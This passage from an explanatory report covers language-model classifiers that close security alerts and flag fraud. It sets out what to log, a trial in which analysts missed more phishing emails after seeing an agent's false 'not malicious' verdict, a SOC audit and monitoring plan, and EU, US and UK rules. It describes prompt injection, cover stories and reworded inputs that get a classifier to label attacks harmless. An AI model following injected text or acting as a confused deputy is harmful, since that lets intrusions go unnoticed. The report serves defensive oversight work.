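| Exact text sent to the model, with the source of each field | whether an outsider's words could have affected the label |
| Length of the original and of the text sent | whether the model judged only part of the item |
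| Versions of the model, prompt, answer list, thresholds and fixed rules | which change started a problem |
| All returned probabilities, or the full answer | how close the decision was, and whether the answer was readable |
| Lookups made, including empty results | whether missing evidence led to a closure |
| Refusals, errors, time-outs and retries | whether the pipeline acted without a valid answer |
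| Action taken, and the rule that allowed it | whether the model or a fixed policy decided |
| Links to other alerts about the same machine or account | whether an attack became a lost case |
| Reviewer's label, and whether they had seen the model's | whether the review was independent |
| Later findings | whether the decision was right |

The text of 450,000 alerts a year comes to roughly 9 gigabytes, at 5,000 tokens per alert and about four characters per token, so it is cheap to store. Privacy is a better reason to limit the log. The text may include employees' emails, their movements, and passwords typed into the wrong field, and a central copy would be valuable to an intruder. The log may also contain prompt injections, so another model that summarises it must treat it as untrusted.

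An operator can store the text separately from the labels, probabilities and version numbers, restrict access to it, and delete it sooner. Once the text is deleted, nobody can rerun the case or check whether the label was right. A hash, or fingerprint, of the text can prove that a surviving copy is genuine but can't restore a deleted one. If intrusions at a company usually take four months to discover, deleting the text after 30 days would remove most of the evidence about missed attacks. The company might instead keep all text for six months, and audited items and confirmed incidents for longer, within legal limits.

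### Do reviewers notice the model's mistakes?

Reviewers notice fewer of a model's mistakes when they see its verdict first, at least when the verdict is a false "safe". The best evidence is a trial with 167 professional analysts, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent in the trial. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of the analysts, 52 worked without the agent, 56 saw its verdicts and explanations, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing about it.

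The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono had to create some. For ten malicious emails, Bono changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and added a plausible explanation. Bono also changed the verdict on five harmless emails to "malicious". The table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer.

| Agent's verdict | Wrong answers by analysts who saw it | Wrong answers by analysts without the agent |
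|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", false | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Not malicious", false | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically clear. A correct "not malicious" verdict prevented many false alarms, while a false one made analysts 2.7 times as likely to miss a malicious email. Each analyst judged one such email, so the percentages mean that about 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the false verdict missed the email, compared with about 9 of the 52 who didn't see it. With so few cases, the true ratio could be from about 1.4 to 5.

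The order of the emails may explain part of the gap. Analysts with the agent first saw the five emails it called malicious, then the 20 it called harmless, including the one with the false verdict. By then they may have expected no more malicious emails, as people do when targets are rare. A comparison with the group that saw the same order without verdicts could show how much this mattered, but Bono compares these errors only with the group that saw a random order.

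This trial is probably the source of a claim that now circulates without its details. According to the subtitle of Antipov's October article on the Russian site SecurityLab, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (2026), analysts whom the AI told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without it. The comparison matches Bono's, whose ratio of 2.7 rounds to three. But that ratio applies only to phishing emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. Each analyst saw one such email and four malicious emails that the agent had classified correctly. By Bono's percentages, analysts with the agent missed about 19% of all five, and analysts without it missed about 18%.

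Bono concludes that people gain little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, and Microsoft's product closes them automatically. The data also support keeping some human review. Of the malicious emails the agent wrongly cleared, analysts who saw its verdict still caught 54% and analysts who worked without the agent caught 83%, while automatic closing would catch none. Reviewing every cleared email may cost too much, but people who check an audit sample should not see the model's label or explanation until they have recorded their own judgment.

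Independent reviewers will raise more false alarms. Those without the agent called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious. At that rate, an audit of 1,000 closed items would produce about 350 suspected misses, nearly all harmless. A second reviewer would have to check these suspected misses before the team calculated an error rate. The false-alarm rate may be lower in an ordinary SOC, because Bono's scoring gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

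Routine closing reports can't replace such an audit. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts usually reused the assistant's text, so a report that agrees with the assistant is weak evidence that the assistant was right. Analysts who had adapted the assistant's instructions to their own habits also trusted it more, but its verdicts were not necessarily more accurate. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure and varying the explanations, sources and confidence figures that the model gives them. Such an experiment could show which ways of presenting a verdict increase over-reliance.

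### A monitoring plan for one SOC

In the organisation with about 1,230 alerts a day, a decision model closes 1,107 of them, and analysts spend about 20 hours reading the other 123. The numbers in this plan are starting points for the team to adjust to its own alerts and costs.

| When | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| At once | errors, time-outs, text that the pipeline cut off, failed lookups | keep the alert open for an analyst |
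| Every day | 10 random closed alerts, 10 from the riskier group and 2 known attacks, all without the model's label | after a confirmed miss, stop automatic closing for that detection rule and search for similar closures |
| Every day | flags for each rule, volume from each log source, counts of each kind of error | if a source goes silent, stop closures that depend on it |
| Every night | 200 stored cases with known answers | read every attack that the model would newly close |
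| Every month | 100 simulated attacks, including types that nobody used for tuning | if more than 17 become lost cases, suspend automatic closing |
| Before any change | the last 30 days of alerts, through both versions | read the alerts that would newly close, or a random sample if there are too many |
| Every three months | memory scans of random computers and an unannounced exercise | add the misses to the stored cases |
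| After an incident | all earlier alerts about the affected machines and accounts | correct the labels and the estimated miss rate |

The daily audit takes about 3.7 hours, which adds 18% to the analysts' reading time. Replaying 30 days of alerts through a new version would cost about $8 at TypeSafe's price. The monthly limit of 17 assumes the pipeline normally loses about 10% of simulated attacks. At that rate, the limit would cause a needless suspension in about 1% of months. If the loss rate rose to 25%, the limit would detect the change about 96% of the time.

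The audit is good at finding widespread failures but can easily miss a single intrusion. If a month of random checks finds no missed attacks, that shows only that fewer than 1% of closed alerts came from real attacks, which still allows up to 11 a day. After a year with no misses found, the limit falls to about 0.08%, or roughly 330 missed attack alerts a year. Alerts about the most important systems therefore need a fixed rule that keeps them open, whatever the audit finds.

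The team also has to decide in advance what it will do when it suspends automatic closing. Reading the extra 1,107 alerts would take about 185 hours a day, which no team of this size could do. The team could instead rank the alerts by risk with a conventional system, read as many as it can, starting with the riskiest, and leave the rest open until it has fixed the classifier.

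## What do laws and official guidance require?

Most of the checks in that monitoring plan are good practice, not legal duties. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but its main duties apply only to a fixed list of uses, which doesn't include ordinary security triage. Even for the listed uses, those duties start in December 2027. The rules that already bind operators mostly protect people whom a classifier wrongly flags, whereas most attackers want the classifier to label something harmful as harmless.

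### Which classifiers are high-risk under the AI Act?

A system is high-risk if its provider, the company that develops or sells it, intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. A second route covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to read the list. They are not law, but in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, Secure Privacy expects regulators to start from them. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

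| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of security alerts in an ordinary company | no | not on the list |
| Cybersecurity tool at a power or water company | no, if it has no other purpose | not a safety component |
| Moderation of posts on a social network | no | not on the list |
| Detection of payment fraud | no | not on the list |
| Detection of fraud in credit applications | no, if that is the main purpose | exception in point 5(b) |
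| Fraud flags on applications for public benefits | yes | a flag can delay or block a benefit |
| Pricing of life or health insurance, with a built-in fraud check | yes | no fraud exception in point 5(c) |

Annex III of the Act includes safety components of critical infrastructure, which Recital 55 distinguishes from cybersecurity components. The Commission's examples of pure cybersecurity tools include ones that detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses. The draft guidelines exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties from the safety category. Under them, a model that closes the alert on an intruder at a waterworks would not be a safety component, although it might seem to meet the Act's definition, which also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property.

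Point 5(b), which Springlex reproduces, lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. The exception applies only to that entry, and a payment-fraud classifier doesn't need it because it doesn't assess anyone's credit. The Commission would apply the exception only where fraud detection is the system's main purpose, though a lender may still use the result in a credit assessment. Tools against money laundering don't get the exception, but they are high-risk only if they also help to assess credit.

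The high-risk entry for insurance has no matching exception for fraud detection. According to the law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a system that prices life or health cover stays high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud check is really a separate system. The entry does not cover a model that only handles claims.

Some security tools may count as high-risk because Annex III of the EU AI Act also covers systems meant to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour. A tool that scores staff as possible insider threats therefore needs a closer legal check than one that reads web server logs.

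A provider can't avoid a high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer. In the Commission's example of benefit fraud, the system is high-risk even though a case handler examines every flagged application. Splitting the work between models doesn't avoid it either, because the Commission treats models that jointly influence a decision as one system.

### What high-risk systems must do, and from when

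The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency could therefore start using a fraud classifier in November 2027 and, if the design stays the same, run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. A company that retrains its model every month will have to decide whether a new version counts as a significant change.

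The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in activemind.legal's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and support monitoring after the sale and during use. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes that deployers, the organisations that use the system, must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, so a fraud classifier's log might omit the exact text the model received, which an investigator would need to find a prompt injection.

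Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause a mistake. Prompt injection fits the last category easily. A cover story is also meant to cause a mistake, but a provider could argue that it exploits no vulnerability, since the same lie would deceive a person too. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, which could apply to a model that retrains on its own decisions.

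The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no number. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

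Providers must also run a monitoring system after the sale, based on a written plan. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the 2026 changes kept this duty and dropped only the compulsory template. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, which would leave providers three months to use it.

The EU AI Act already requires providers and deployers of every classifier in this field, high-risk or not, to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems. Since July 2026, the Act has made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. Training analysts to recognise a cover story would be a sensible way to comply, but the Act doesn't require it.

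### What platforms must disclose about moderation

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, has applied in full since February 2024. Its rules for automated moderation cover reporting, explanations and complaints.

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Most do so once a year. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report every six months and break the figures down by language. Small companies are generally exempt.

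Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automation to find the content or make the decision. This requirement doesn't cover deceptive bulk advertising, so platforms don't have to give spammers an explanation. Other users who are testing a classifier's limits can learn the result of each attempt and the rule involved from the statement, though the platform need not reveal a score.

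Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain about a platform's moderation decisions. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on each complaint, and the platform can't rely on automation alone. The original removal can still be fully automatic. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so a harmful post that evaded the classifier can reach a human reviewer, but only if somebody reports it first.

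A published error rate is unlikely to reveal manipulation, especially if the platform calculates it from removals it later reversed. Suppose a platform automatically removes 1,000,000 posts in six months and restores 20,000 after complaints, an error rate of 2.00%. If spammers had reworded 5,000 of the removed posts so that the classifier passed them, the platform would have removed 995,000, restored the same 20,000 and reported 2.01%. An attack that got 5,000 more legitimate posts removed would be easier to see. If the platform restored them all after complaints, the rate would rise to 2.49%, although a faulty software update could have the same effect.

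An error rate based on reversed removals also leaves out the violations the classifier missed, which were the large majority in the Bluesky sample Majumdar and colleagues checked. A rate based on a random sample of all posts would include them, but a six-month average could still hide a short campaign. Such a rate also wouldn't separate attacks from ordinary mistakes. To tell them apart, a platform would have to look for accounts that submit many versions of the same post.

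Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks, including how intentional manipulation of the service affects those risks. The 2026 regulation makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessing AI built into these platforms. It also gives the Commission's AI Office, rather than national regulators, the power to enforce the AI Act on them.

### Automated decisions about individuals

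The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Recital 71 includes fraud monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise these decisions.

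Refusing an insurance claim or closing a bank account could meet the test in Article 22. Holding one payment for an hour probably wouldn't, and closing a security alert usually isn't a decision about a person. Article 22 would also be of little use to a customer who loses money because a bank's model labelled a fraudulent payment "harmless", since it was written for people who are the target of a decision.

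A decision may still fall under the rule on automated decisions if a person merely confirms the model's answer. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that staff almost always follow.

### Guidance for US banks

The main US guidance on banks' models is not binding and excludes generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced it in *Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April, on behalf of itself, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces guidance from 2011 and covers testing, validation, monitoring and vendor products. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank solely for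 departing from it.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A conventional fraud-scoring model meets this definition. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing, so it does not cover a general language model that reads a payment note and writes "suspicious".

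It is less clear whether the guidance covers decision models, because the OCC's bulletin doesn't define generative AI. A bank could argue that a decision model is covered because it writes no text and returns a probability, which is a quantitative estimate. But Microsoft built its decision model from a general model that does generate text, so the bank could also argue that it isn't covered. It is safer to validate the model as though the guidance applied, since the attacks work on both decision models and generative ones.

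For tools outside the guidance, a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* refers banks to their own risk management and governance practices. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Legal duties, such as reporting suspicious transactions, apply whichever tool a bank uses.

### Advice on manipulated inputs

Official security advice fits these attacks better than the law does, but following it is voluntary. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special powers on their behalf. The advice is to limit the model's powers with fixed safeguards outside it, and to consider not using a language model if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

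David C also recommends a rule from a public discussion between developers. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The rule was meant for models that use tools such as email, but it also affects triage. A stranger who sends a web request has no right to close security alerts, so a model that has read the stranger's text shouldn't be able to close them either. Following the rule strictly would end automatic closing for almost every alert with a field that outsiders can write to. Most operators would find that too burdensome, but they could apply the rule to their most important systems.

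The monitoring advice applies less well to classifiers. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output and watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts. The full log is just as useful for a classifier, but a classifier that only returns labels makes no tool calls to monitor.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and treats predictive and generative AI separately. Both parts apply to a language-model classifier, which does a predictive job but has a generative model's weaknesses. A team that read only the generative part would find prompt injection but could miss the material on evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to get a wrong label.

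NIST describes adversarial training as a defence against evasion and cleaning training data as a defence against poisoning. For injected instructions, it suggests designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, for example by limiting the permissions of models that handle untrusted text. It also warns that current defences have limits and that making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy.

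### Uses that the rules leave out

In the EU, an ordinary company that uses a model to close security alerts, filter mail, scan software packages for malicious code, or check car and home insurance claims for fraud has almost no AI-specific duties beyond AI literacy for staff. In the US, even the voluntary model-risk guidance does not cover a bank that uses a general language model to clear fraud flags. British and American security advice is relevant to all of these companies, but it does not limit how many attacks a classifier may miss.

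General security law applies to some of these organisations. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires companies in sectors such as energy, health and banking to manage cyber risks and have procedures for assessing whether their measures work. A triage model would be one of those measures, so auditing the alerts it closes could help a company show that it complies. Companies must also give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If a model closes every alert from an intrusion, the company may not become aware of it, so the 24-hour period may not start.

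Where laws and guidance leave one of these gaps, an organisation has to set its own limit on missed attacks. If it buys the classifier, the contract can also require the vendor to announce model changes, allow adversarial testing and supply the records needed to investigate a wrong label.
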